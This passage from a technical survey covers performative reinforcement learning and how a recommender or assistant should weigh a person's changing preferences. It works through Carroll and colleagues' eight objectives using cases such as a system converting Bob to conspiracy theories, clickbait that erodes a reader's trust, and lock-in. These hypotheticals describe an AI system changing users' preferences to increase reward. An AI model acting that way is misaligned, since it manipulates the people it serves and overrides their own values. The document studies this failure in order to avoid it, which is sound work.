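$$(1 - p_t)\,p + 0.4(1 - p) - \frac{\lambda}{2}p^2$$

which gives $p_{t+1} = (0.6 - p_t)/\lambda$, or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

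| Retrainings so far | $p$ without a penalty | Value | $p$ with $\lambda = 2$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.484 |

With the penalty, the sequence converges to $p = 0.2$, where the value before subtracting the penalty is 0.48. Each retraining halves the distance to 0.2. For other penalty strengths $\lambda$, the resting point is $0.6/(1 + \lambda)$ and each retraining divides the distance to it by $\lambda$, so the sequence converges only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1. At exactly 1, the site alternates between 0 and 0.6. A very large $\lambda$ makes the sequence converge quickly, but to a policy that hardly uses A.

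Luck partly explains why the penalised policy earns more than the stable mix. Every extra showing of A lowers what the other showings earn. Retraining ignores this loss, and a penalty on A's share happens to stand in for it. Mandal and colleagues penalise all actions alike, which pulls the policy towards equal shares. With a penalty like theirs and $\lambda = 2$, the site would settle at $p = 0.52$ and earn about 0.44.

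Their general results use the *occupancy measure* $d$, which records how often, with later steps discounted, a policy takes each action in each state. They assume that the environment responds gradually to it:

$$\|r_d - r_{d'}\| \le \varepsilon_r \|d - d'\|, \qquad \|P_d - P_{d'}\| \le \varepsilon_p \|d - d'\|$$

The constants $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how sensitive rewards and transitions are to a change of policy. This assumption guarantees that a stable occupancy measure exists, though retraining may not find it. With $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

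$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

For any fixed sensitivity, some $\lambda$ is large enough, but it may be too large to be useful. With two states, $\gamma = 0.9$, transitions that do not respond to the policy and $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 6,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that strong far outweighs them, and the learner spreads its actions almost evenly. Mandal and colleagues also bound the distance from the performative optimum. Their bound goes to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, but one of its factors is about 46,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. They expect a more careful analysis to improve the bound.

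Mandal and colleagues simulated retraining on a grid where one agent steers towards a goal while other agents can override its moves for a small penalty. The steering agent retrained repeatedly, and the others adjusted to each new policy. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to settle when the others reacted very sharply to small differences in value. With a milder reaction, it settled only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and a larger $\lambda$ made it settle faster. These effects seem to go in the direction the theory predicts, at least in a small simulation without human participants.

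The learner can take a small step towards the policy that currently looks better instead of optimising fully each time. Mandal and colleagues prove that this also converges in the penalised problem if the steps are small, the penalty is strong enough and the transitions are not too sensitive. On the news site, small steps converge even without a penalty. If the site moves halfway towards 0.6 at each retraining, $p$ goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The value rises from 0.4 to its maximum of 0.49, then falls back towards 0.4.

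A real site also has only the data that its current policy collects. At $p = 0$ it never shows A, so its data cannot reveal that A would earn 1. To learn from samples, Mandal and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that the deployed policy already takes, with some minimum frequency, the actions that would be best in the new environment.

The same loop can occur within a single agent. In active inference, a theory of behaviour, an agent plans with its own model of the world and keeps updating that model. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that the agent's internal reward then depends on the policy it last used, because that policy produced the data used to update the model. The paper adopts the same sensitivity assumption and leaves open whether the loop converges.

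### Slow environments and large ones

People rarely adapt to a new policy at once. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each new environment depend on both the previous environment and the deployed policy. They assume both influences are limited, so an environment left under one policy approaches the same limit whatever its starting point. They define stability with respect to that limit.

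Suppose A's reward moves only halfway towards $1 - p$ after each deployment. With the penalty and $\lambda = 2$, the site's choices are 0, 0.3, 0.225 and 0.206. They overshoot 0.2 at the first retraining and then fall steadily towards it instead of alternating above and below it. Without the penalty, the site still ends up switching between all A and no A, because it keeps retraining on data from an environment that has not finished changing.

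One remedy is to keep each policy for several rounds before retraining. Rank and colleagues show that this delay allows a weaker penalty when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. Their own algorithm, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining, also pools the data from those rounds. It needs fewer samples per round, especially when the environment depends strongly on its past, and it converged fastest in their simulations.

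Another problem is that the bound on $\lambda$ grows with the number of states $S$, and a realistic recommender has far too many states to list. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of a limited number of known features. A policy can change the weights but not the features. The conditions for convergence then involve the number of features instead of the number of states.

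In exchange, they need more assumptions. The weights must respond gradually to the policy, and the transitions' response must stay below a fixed limit, however large the penalty. The features must not be redundant. Any two different occupancy measures must also differ by some minimum amount in their features, since otherwise retraining could settle on a policy that resembles the stable one only in its features. This last condition is hard to meet when there are many more states than features, because policies can easily differ without changing the features.

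### Responses that jump

All these results depend on a gradual response, but real responses often have thresholds. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at that cutoff. They also give an example in which no stable model exists. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction exceeds 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single prediction matches the outcome it causes.

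Their solution is to randomise over several models. Suppose the forecaster picks 0.5 or 0.51 with equal probability. Predicting 0.5 leads to the outcome 1 and a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.51 leads to the outcome 0 and a squared error of about 0.26. The average error is about 0.255. For those same outcomes, the best fixed prediction would be 0.5, with an average error of 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.005 of being stable. Farina and Perdomo prove that a forecaster can always approach such mixtures with a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average error over time comes to match that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A random draw from the models the algorithm has deployed is then nearly stable, however abruptly people respond.

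Their theorem covers prediction, but in reinforcement learning a policy also affects which states the agent reaches. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this weakens the result. A mixture of policies is *globally* stable if no single policy would do better, on average, across the environments that the mixture produces. It is *locally* stable if no small adjustment would do better. A no-regret method reaches local stability without any assumption about how the environment responds, but for some environments no mixture is globally stable.

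Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps that an agent has to survive to earn any reward. In a two-step version, there are two actions at each step, one safe and one fatal, and the environment chooses the fatal action to minimize the deployed policy's chance of survival. The best the agent can do is choose almost at random, which gives it about a one-in-four chance. Suppose it alternates at random between two nearly even policies, one leaning slightly towards each action, so that each action is safe half the time. This mixture passes the local test because committing to the first action at only one step would not improve survival, which would be 50% when that action is safe and 0% when it is not, an average of a quarter. The mixture fails the global test because committing to the first action at both steps would give 100% and 0%, an average of a half.

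To come close to global stability, Mandal assumes a *bounded transition range*, which means that under any policy the transition probabilities stay within a distance $\varepsilon_P$ of some fixed reference. They can change abruptly within that range, and the rewards can respond to the policy in any way. After long training, the remaining gap is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, this bound is 9, while the most a policy could earn in total is 10. Mandal also proves that, with limited data, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, which is about 0.01 in this example. The best possible guarantee could lie anywhere between these two figures.

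Both kinds of stability also require people to respond to the particular policy drawn on each occasion rather than to the mixture as a whole. But readers who get to know a site over several months may well respond to the mixture.

### Aiming for the optimum

To find the optimum, a learner has to account for the environment's response. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this by experiment. It deploys slightly different versions of a policy, measures the reward each one gets in the environment it produces, and moves in the direction of higher reward. If the news site is at $p = 0.2$, it can try 0.19 and 0.21. These give rewards of 0.4779 and 0.4819, so it should show A more often. At the stable mix of 0.6, retraining finds nothing to improve, but the same test would lead the site to show A less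 often.

Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm comes as close to the optimum as desired under four assumptions. The environment must respond gradually, the rate of its response must also change gradually, and every policy must visit every state with some minimum frequency. The objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which must be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The optimum is therefore that of the objective with the bonus included. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes at least 10,000 times as many evaluations. Chen and Huang report only a small simulation, where extra evaluations take only computing time. On a live service, each evaluation would mean trying a policy on real users and waiting for them to adapt.

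Basu and colleagues instead calculate the direction of improvement from a model of how rewards and transitions respond to the policy. In simulation, their algorithm earned clearly more reward than two retraining methods that aim for stability. They prove only that, if the responses are smooth and take a particular mathematical form, the result is within $\epsilon + 1/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the second term is 10, which is the most any policy could earn in total if no single reward exceeded 1, so the evidence for the algorithm comes mostly from the simulations.

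### A reward that the policy helps to create

The news-site calculations did not depend on why A earned less as the site showed it more. Visitors might have grown bored with it, or rival sites might have copied it. Mandal and Radanović mention a news recommender that affects people's preferences as one of their motivating cases, but their model treats a changed preference the same way as a crowded road. Both change $r_\pi$, and the learner's success is measured by the total reward under the changed $r_\pi$.

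Suppose A is an acquired taste, so that each showing earns $p$ instead of $1 - p$. The average reward is then $p^2 + 0.4(1 - p)$. Never showing A and always showing A are both stable, but the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 1, which is the optimum. A site that starts at $p = 0.3$ and retrains will drop A, because A earns 0.3 and B earns 0.4. A site that starts there and follows the performative value will show A more and more, because that value rises with $p$ above 0.2, until visitors see nothing else and like it. The reward is the same whether A is chamber music or a conspiracy theory. Methods that find the performative optimum are therefore also better at finding ways to increase reward by changing people.

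The designer can choose any reward for $r_\pi$, including one that values A by the tastes visitors had before the site influenced them, and the mathematics works just as well. But the designer has to decide whose valuation to use before writing down $r_\pi$, and the framework gives no rule for making that choice. It also keeps only one valuation for each policy, while a DR-MDP records how visitors would value the same page by both their earlier and their later tastes.

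## Deciding whose evaluation counts when preferences change

The philosopher Bricker points out in *Prudence* that we judge whether somebody has lived prudently by his own idea of what is good, which may change so much over a lifetime that his earlier and later selves radically conflict. Anyone who designs a system to serve such a person has to decide which self to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could choose for a DR-MDP and argue that each has a serious weakness.

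In the formulas below, $r_t^{\theta}$ is the value of step $t$ according to $R_\theta$. The person starts with $\theta_0$, has $\theta_t$ when step $t$ begins and ends with $\theta_H$. The inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, always does nothing. The last column gives the result for Bob if he starts as the natural Bob and the system plans three steps ahead. The natural Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100, while the influenced Bob values them at −100 and 100, respectively.

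| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t^{\theta_t}\right]$ | Shows him the theories |
| Final reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t^{\theta_H}\right]$ | Shows him the theories |
| Initial reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t^{\theta_0}\right]$ | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t^{\theta}\right]$ | Leaves him alone |
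| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies with $P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[r_t^{\theta_t}\right]$, separately at each step | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t^{\theta^*}\right]$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
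| ParetoUD | No single total; a policy has to pass two tests | Leaves him alone |

### Asking Bob during, after or before

Real-time reward evaluates each step by the preferences Bob has when the step begins. This seems natural because the person living through a moment is arguably the best judge of it. Under this reward, only the first showing counts against converting Bob, so whether the system converts him depends on how far ahead it plans.

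| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead therefore leaves Bob alone, and one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him. The exact value of being left alone hardly matters here, since any value between 0 and about 33 would put the switch at three steps. (An appendix table in the paper classes converting Bob as optimal at every horizon, which conflicts with the main text and with these sums.)

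A defender of real-time reward could accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more from his new beliefs than he lost in acquiring them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that well-being adds up over time and that a point means the same to both Bobs. A defender might also say that the natural Bob should have objected more strongly if he minded so much. With ten steps ahead, he would have to rate the first showing below −800 to prevent his conversion. But if he may make his ratings more extreme to get his way, so may the influenced Bob, and this could continue forever.

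Maximizing real-time reward can even violate a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another example from the paper, a person's original self values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while her changed self values them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, so the problem isn't normatively ambiguous. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Judged by either reward function alone, the second course is 10 points worse than the first. All of the gain comes from the extra 20 points that the changed self gives to both actions. Training a reward model on comparisons could not confirm those extra points, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the system should move her to the higher-reward state anyway,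 and conclude that it should respect the preference her selves share.

Final reward evaluates every step with the reward function that Bob ends up with. Its rationale is that people often understand what was good for them only in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it to RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it. But here the system can choose which version of Bob does the evaluating. Converting him earns 100 points in a single step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Under real-time reward, the natural Bob's objection at least subtracted 100 points from the system's total. Under final reward, his objection is not counted, so the system converts him at every horizon.

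The initial reward objective scores every step with the reward function Bob starts with, so the system gains nothing by making him easier to please and does not try to change the natural Bob. This result, which seems right, depends on Bob starting as his natural self. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step to keep him that way. If he returns to his natural self by chance, the system converts him again, against his current wishes.

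This is called lock-in, a term from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of an entire society. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person whom a system keeps at the preferences it first measured. Measuring Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, because once he is locked in, he will still say he wants to see the theories.

Lock-in can happen even with preferences less strange than Bob's. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, it may keep encouraging those habits, even if he would have come to question them himself. Or suppose a player in the cooking game starts out caring only about plates and the score. She wanders into a corner of the kitchen and decides to bring back an onion, because it is on her way and will help the score. Putting it in the pot would make her like the onion job more,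 and she would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises her initial reward would therefore stop her from putting the onion in the pot.

### The unhappy poet

Maximizing initial reward can also lead a person away from his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

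In the paper, the unhappy poet values each step of his new life at −10. The other numbers here are invented, and each step lasts a month.

| Reward function | A month without poetry | A month of poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek | 0 | 10 |
| Unhappy poet | 0 | −10 |

If the assistant encourages Derek this month, he will be an unhappy poet next month. If it doesn't, he will be an ambitious man who writes nothing. Encouraging him throughout a three-month period produces one month without poetry and two months with it. His initial reward function values this at 20, so an assistant that maximises initial reward encourages him. By the reward function he holds in each month, the period is worth −20, because once he is a poet he no longer wants to be one. The assistant would still encourage him if each month as a poet were worth −1,000 to him by then instead of −10.

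Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone, which is the more humane result. Final reward has an odder result, in which the assistant encourages him for two months and stops in the third, so that he is ambitious again when he looks back on two months of poetry with satisfaction.

An assistant could instead make a new plan every month, based on what Derek wants by then. It would encourage him to take up poetry while he was ambitious and stop as soon as he was an unhappy poet. He would then regain his ambition, and the assistant would start encouraging him again. Replanning avoids holding Derek to his first ambition, but he would keep taking up poetry and giving it up.

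### Leaving the person as he would have been

People change even without an AI system. Natural shifts reward allows for this by valuing each step with the reward function the person would have had at that time if the system had not acted. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would become the natural Bob from the second step on if the system did nothing. The system plans to show him the theories once, for 100 points, and then leave him alone for 10 points a step. This plan avoids lock-in. But if the system replans at every step, Bob is still a conspiracy theorist each time, so it shows him the theories again and never leaves him alone.

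Natural shifts reward doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so this objective scores every month by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant encourages him just as it would under initial reward. The objective also uses the natural course of events as its standard, even if that course is bad. If a lonely man would have become steadily more bitter on his own, the system has to act on his increasingly bitter preferences.

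Constrained real-time reward lets the system maximise real-time reward only with policies that leave every possible sequence of reward functions exactly as likely as under inaction. The system can book Bob a flight if that doesn't change what he values, but it can't show him the theories. The same constraint would stop a tutor from helping a pupil to enjoy mathematics. If someone has a 1% chance of taking up running without the system, the constraint forbids a policy that raises the chance even to 2%. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective.

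A myopic system maximizes only the reward from its next step, which is meant to remove any incentive to change people for later gain. It leaves the natural Bob alone but keeps showing the theories to a Bob who already believes them. But some influence raises the reward immediately. As an invented example, suppose a reader who trusts a news site values clickbait at 10 and proper news at 8, but after one piece of clickbait she stops trusting the site and values whatever it shows her at 2. Over three steps, proper news gives a total reward of 24 and clickbait gives 14, yet a myopic system chooses clickbait because its immediate reward is higher. A myopic system is also less useful because it can't plan a course of lessons that starts with something dull.

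A designer who is sure that one particular self has the right values can avoid these problems by using that self's reward function, $\theta^*$, throughout, an objective called privileged reward. The system leaves Bob alone if $\theta^*$ is the natural Bob's reward function and converts him if it is the influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with the objective if the choice of $\theta^*$ leads to good behaviour, but the objective doesn't help the designer make that choice.

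Some philosophers would use the evaluation of an ideal version of the person. Richard Brandt described an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* similarly refers to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can consult such a person, so someone has to guess the answers. Even if $\theta^*$ is well chosen, the person may not keep those preferences. If Derek's ambition really is his truest wish, maximizing privileged reward still makes him a poet who hates poetry.

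### ParetoUD and the veto of every self

The last objective allows influence, but only if every self accepts the policy. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* if no reachable reward function rates it below inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

As before, $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total when $R_\theta$ applies at every step. Inaction always passes this test because it is exactly as good as itself, so a second test rules it out when a better policy is available. An unambiguously desirable policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good by every reward function and strictly better by at least one. ParetoUD accepts any policy that passes both tests.

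In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either or can do nothing, in which case Taylor stays stuck. These invented numbers fit the story:

| Reward function | Do nothing | Persuade to cook | Persuade to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

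Doing nothing fails the second test, because every Taylor prefers either career to doing nothing. Both forms of persuasion pass. Replacing one with the other would help one future Taylor and hurt the other, so ParetoUD doesn't determine which to choose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could borrow methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to divide gains fairly. An arbitrary choice at least avoids comparing one Taylor's points with another's.

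Unambiguous desirability resembles a proposal about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues describe the debate, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgment afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can cause her to approve of it, so he requires her agreement both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends his condition from single nudges to whole policies, and from the person's selves before and after a nudge to every self that some policy could bring about.

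For Bob, the rule permits only inaction, because the natural Bob gives inaction the highest possible total and any showing lowers that total. In general, if inaction is the only best policy under even one reachable reward function, no other policy can be unambiguously desirable.

ParetoUD gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the system could also show Bob cookery videos, which would leave him as the natural Bob. The natural Bob values the videos at 20, twice as much as being left alone. The influenced Bob can't stand them and values them at −150, compared with −100 for being left alone. ParetoUD therefore forbids the videos, even though Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only if the system made him one. One could exclude the influenced Bob from $\Theta$, but then somebody would have to decide which selves are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues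 accept that ParetoUD is very conservative. They say that if it leaves a system nothing useful to do, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

They also say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In one of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, which gives him a reward of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. The initial Charlie values drinking two units at 0. The anxious Charlie values it at −5, mostly because of his anxiety.

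Carroll and colleagues report that ParetoUD recommends frightening Charlie, and they mark the result as hard to assess. The policy passes the first test because every Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Anxious Charlie gets −5 a day with two units and would get −6 with one, if each missing unit lowers his reward by a point, so he too prefers the policy to inaction. His anxiety doesn't count against the policy because the comparison subtracts the same amount for it in both cases. Yet by the reward function he holds at the time, Charlie's daily reward falls from −1 to −5. So ParetoUD can permit influence that looks plainly bad, as well as forbid much that looks good.

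### Philosophers on choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have mostly asked what a person should choose for herself when the choice will change her. Parfit considered the ideal of caring equally about every moment of one's life. Carroll and colleagues report that he thought this impossible in practice, because a person always evaluates her life at some particular time. He also discussed the *present-aim theory*, under which she should act on what she wants now and give no special weight to what she will want later. The objective closest to this theory is initial reward, perhaps with replanning. Under the *self-interest theory*, she should do what will be best for her in the long run. This theory has no clear formula, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify which self decides what is best.

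The argument for giving past desires some weight is that some desires are not meant to lapse when they fade. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it by then, but Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him miserable. If such a desire kept its force forever, however, a woman of fifty might have to become an astronaut because she had her heart set on it at seven. A present-aim theorist avoids this by giving no weight to desires a person no longer has. But on this view, Derek may take up poetry today knowing that he will abandon it next month. The theorist could reply that Derek can care now about his later happiness, in which case his present aims already count against poetry, but this reply works only for people who do care about their later happiness.

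Krister Bykvist, by contrast, argues that other lives' opinions don't count. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. He argues that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant, and that what matters is how she feels about a life while leading it. Some invented numbers show what this excludes:

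| | Value of married life | Value of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 5 |

The 6 and the 8 are her ratings of the life she isn't leading. On a simple reading of Bykvist's principle, she should compare 4 with 5 and stay single. If she is single now and follows her present preferences, she will compare 8 with 5 and marry.

Real-time reward is the closest of the eight objectives to Bykvist's principle, and both favour a happy conspiracy theorist over a moderately contented Bob. Carroll and colleagues object that the principle relies on the judgment of future selves, which is questionable if somebody else has shaped that judgment. One could reply that Bykvist is asking what is prudent for a person who chooses her own future. Nobody manipulates her into the marriage. The principle might therefore be right for her but wrong for a system that chooses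 on her behalf.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that we risk incoherence if we hold both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a woman would be content if she married but would then prefer single life, and would be miserable if she stayed single. Her desires make married life good for her and single life bad, so married life should be better for her. But if she marries, her preferences make single life better. Someone who wants to base a reward function on what people want would have to give up or restrict one of these two ideas.

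Pettigrew would let all the selves count. In his 2019 theory, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a person should choose by a weighted average of her selves' utilities. Applied to a DR-MDP, a simple version is to maximise

$$\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} w_\theta V_\theta(\pi)$$

with weights $w_\theta$ that add up to 1. For Bob, each showing instead of a step of inaction costs the natural Bob 110 points and gains the influenced Bob 200. The system therefore converts him if the influenced Bob's weight is above about 0.35, which includes the case of equal weights. If we divide the influenced Bob's rewards by 100, his weight has to exceed 0.98. The weights can't do their job unless the two Bobs' points are on a common scale.

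Carroll and colleagues also ask who sets the weights. If a person resets them at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose the ambitious Derek gives his own utilities a weight of 0.8 and the unhappy poet's 0.2. A month of poetry is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so he takes it up. If the poet favours himself by the same margin, he values the next month at −6 and gives up. An AI system could fix the weights at the start, but this would again lead to lock-in, because Derek would have to live by weights he chose before he knew what a poet's life was like.

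Giving the influenced Bob a low weight could also double count, because the natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist one day. Pettigrew separates *local* utilities, which express what a person values at one time, from *global* ones, which also give weight to her local utilities at other times and which she should use to decide. The natural Bob's local utility would then leave out his opinion of his future self. This resolves the problem in theory, but a designer would need some way to ask Bob for his local utility without that opinion mixed in.

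Paul doubts that a decision that changes the self can have any rational basis. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had made a related argument about "big decisions", which replace the standards a person would need to judge them. On this view, it is a mistake to search for the correct objective, because no standard has authority before the choice. But Taylor's case suggests that some of these decisions are easy. All three Taylors prefer a career to being stuck, so persuading Taylor to pick one seems reasonable. Paul could answer that the hard part is choosing between cooking and teaching, where the future Taylors disagree and even ParetoUD favors neither. Pettigrew offers his weights for this kind of choice. Paul did not find his theory convincing, but Carroll and colleagues regard it as a significant step forward.

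Her scepticism is harder to apply to an AI system than to a person thinking about her own life. Declining to choose also leads to a particular future self, so the system's designers need some rule even if none is uniquely rational.

### Would another objective do better?

For each of the eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues give at least one example where it leads to influence that seems wrong or prevents help that seems right. These examples show that none of the objectives is safe to use everywhere, provided one shares their reactions to the examples, and they concede that readers may not. Anyone who thinks that a happily converted Bob is better off, for instance, has no reason to count that example against real-time reward.

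The examples don't prove that every possible objective has such a fault, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist. But in a normatively ambiguous problem, no policy is best for every self, so every objective leaves at least one self with less than it could have had. This alone is hardly a serious fault, since most people would accept an outcome that the influenced Bob likes less.

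It is easy to test a ninth objective. Suppose a designer decides to make the worst-off self as well off as possible, an idea familiar from theories of justice. These are the three-step totals for Bob, with each reward function applied throughout:

| Times the system shows the theories | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | −100 |
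| 2 | −190 | 100 | −190 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | −300 |

The system would show Bob the theories once and leave him alone twice. This satisfies neither Bob, and it exposes the natural Bob to theories he never wanted to see, for the sake of a self that the system would create. The objective also needs a common scale for the two Bobs' preferences. It therefore fares no better than real-time reward, though its failure doesn't rule out other objectives.

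Seven of the eight objectives maximise a reward or a sum of rewards, and ParetoUD compares sums, so none of them can distinguish a life that improves from one with the same rewards in reverse order. Some philosophers argue that this order matters. Connie Rosati, for example, discusses the view that the way we think of the story of our life contributes to our well-being in its own right. A reward that depends on history could take the order into account. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also differs from the eight objectives. It maximises an estimate of a person's well-being within limits set by her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about how a system may change what she wants.

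The earlier comparison of Bob with Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, counts against every objective that depends only on a problem's mathematical structure, not just the eight objectives. This argument holds only if Bob should be left alone and Diana should get her nudge.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and relatives whose wishes change without a theory of which self should count. They suggest aiming for behaviour that people find acceptable instead of a definitive best answer. All of their comparisons assume that the system is given each of the person's reward functions and what causes her to change from one to another. In practice, it would have to learn both.

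## Learning a reward that changes over time

A system that serves a person whose preferences change usually has to learn what she wants from her choices and answers. Suppose she chooses between A and B 200 times, picking A in 80 of the first 100 choices but only 20 of the next 100. Fitting one reward function to all 200 choices would give the estimate that she picks A half the time, which is wrong for both periods. A method that lets the reward function change also needs an assumption about how it changes.

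### Fitting a fixed reward to changing choices

As with the earlier spring and autumn comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model with fixed rewards predicts an even chance for every comparison. Statisticians measure fit with the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded choices. It is never above 0, and values closer to 0 mean a better fit.

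| Model | Log-odds of A, first 100 | Log-odds of A, next 100 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward function | 0 | 0 | −138.6 |
| A separate one for each period | +1.39 | −1.39 | −100.1 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model they equal the reward of A minus the reward of B, so this difference changes sign in the second fit.

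An extra parameter nearly always improves the fit a little. If her preferences had stayed the same, the average improvement would be about 0.5, but here it is 38.5. Splitting the data further would improve the fit again. With a separate reward for every choice, the log-likelihood would reach a perfect 0, but the model could not predict choice 201. Researchers therefore limit how the reward may change and test their methods on data not used for fitting.

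The two-period fit describes the change but doesn't explain it. She may have grown tired of A. The context may have changed, for example if A is a café with outdoor tables and winter has come. Or the system may have caused the change by recommending B every day. All three explanations fit the same 200 choices equally well.

One can test for a change of context by bringing back the old context. If she picks A 80% of the time on a warm day in January, the weather explains the difference. To find out whether the system is responsible, one can randomly assign many similar people to use it or go without. Suppose A's share falls from 80% to 60% among those without the system and from 80% to 20% among those with it. On average, the system then caused 40 percentage points of the 60-point drop, and the other 20 would have happened without it. Random assignment matters because the tastes of people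 who choose to use a system may already be changing.

This comparison gives an average effect, which may not apply to her. Switching the system off for her alone would show whether she returns to A, but if the recommendations gave her a lasting taste for B, she will keep choosing B and the system will wrongly appear to have had no influence.

### Rewards that drift

Much of the work on fitting changing rewards comes from neuroscience, where researchers want to know what an animal is seeking at each moment. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at a port in one dead end, while another ten were not thirsty and had no port.

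Their method, dynamic IRL, builds the reward from a few *goal maps*. Each map gives every location a number, for example a high one for the water port and low ones elsewhere. The reward of location $s$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_k$$

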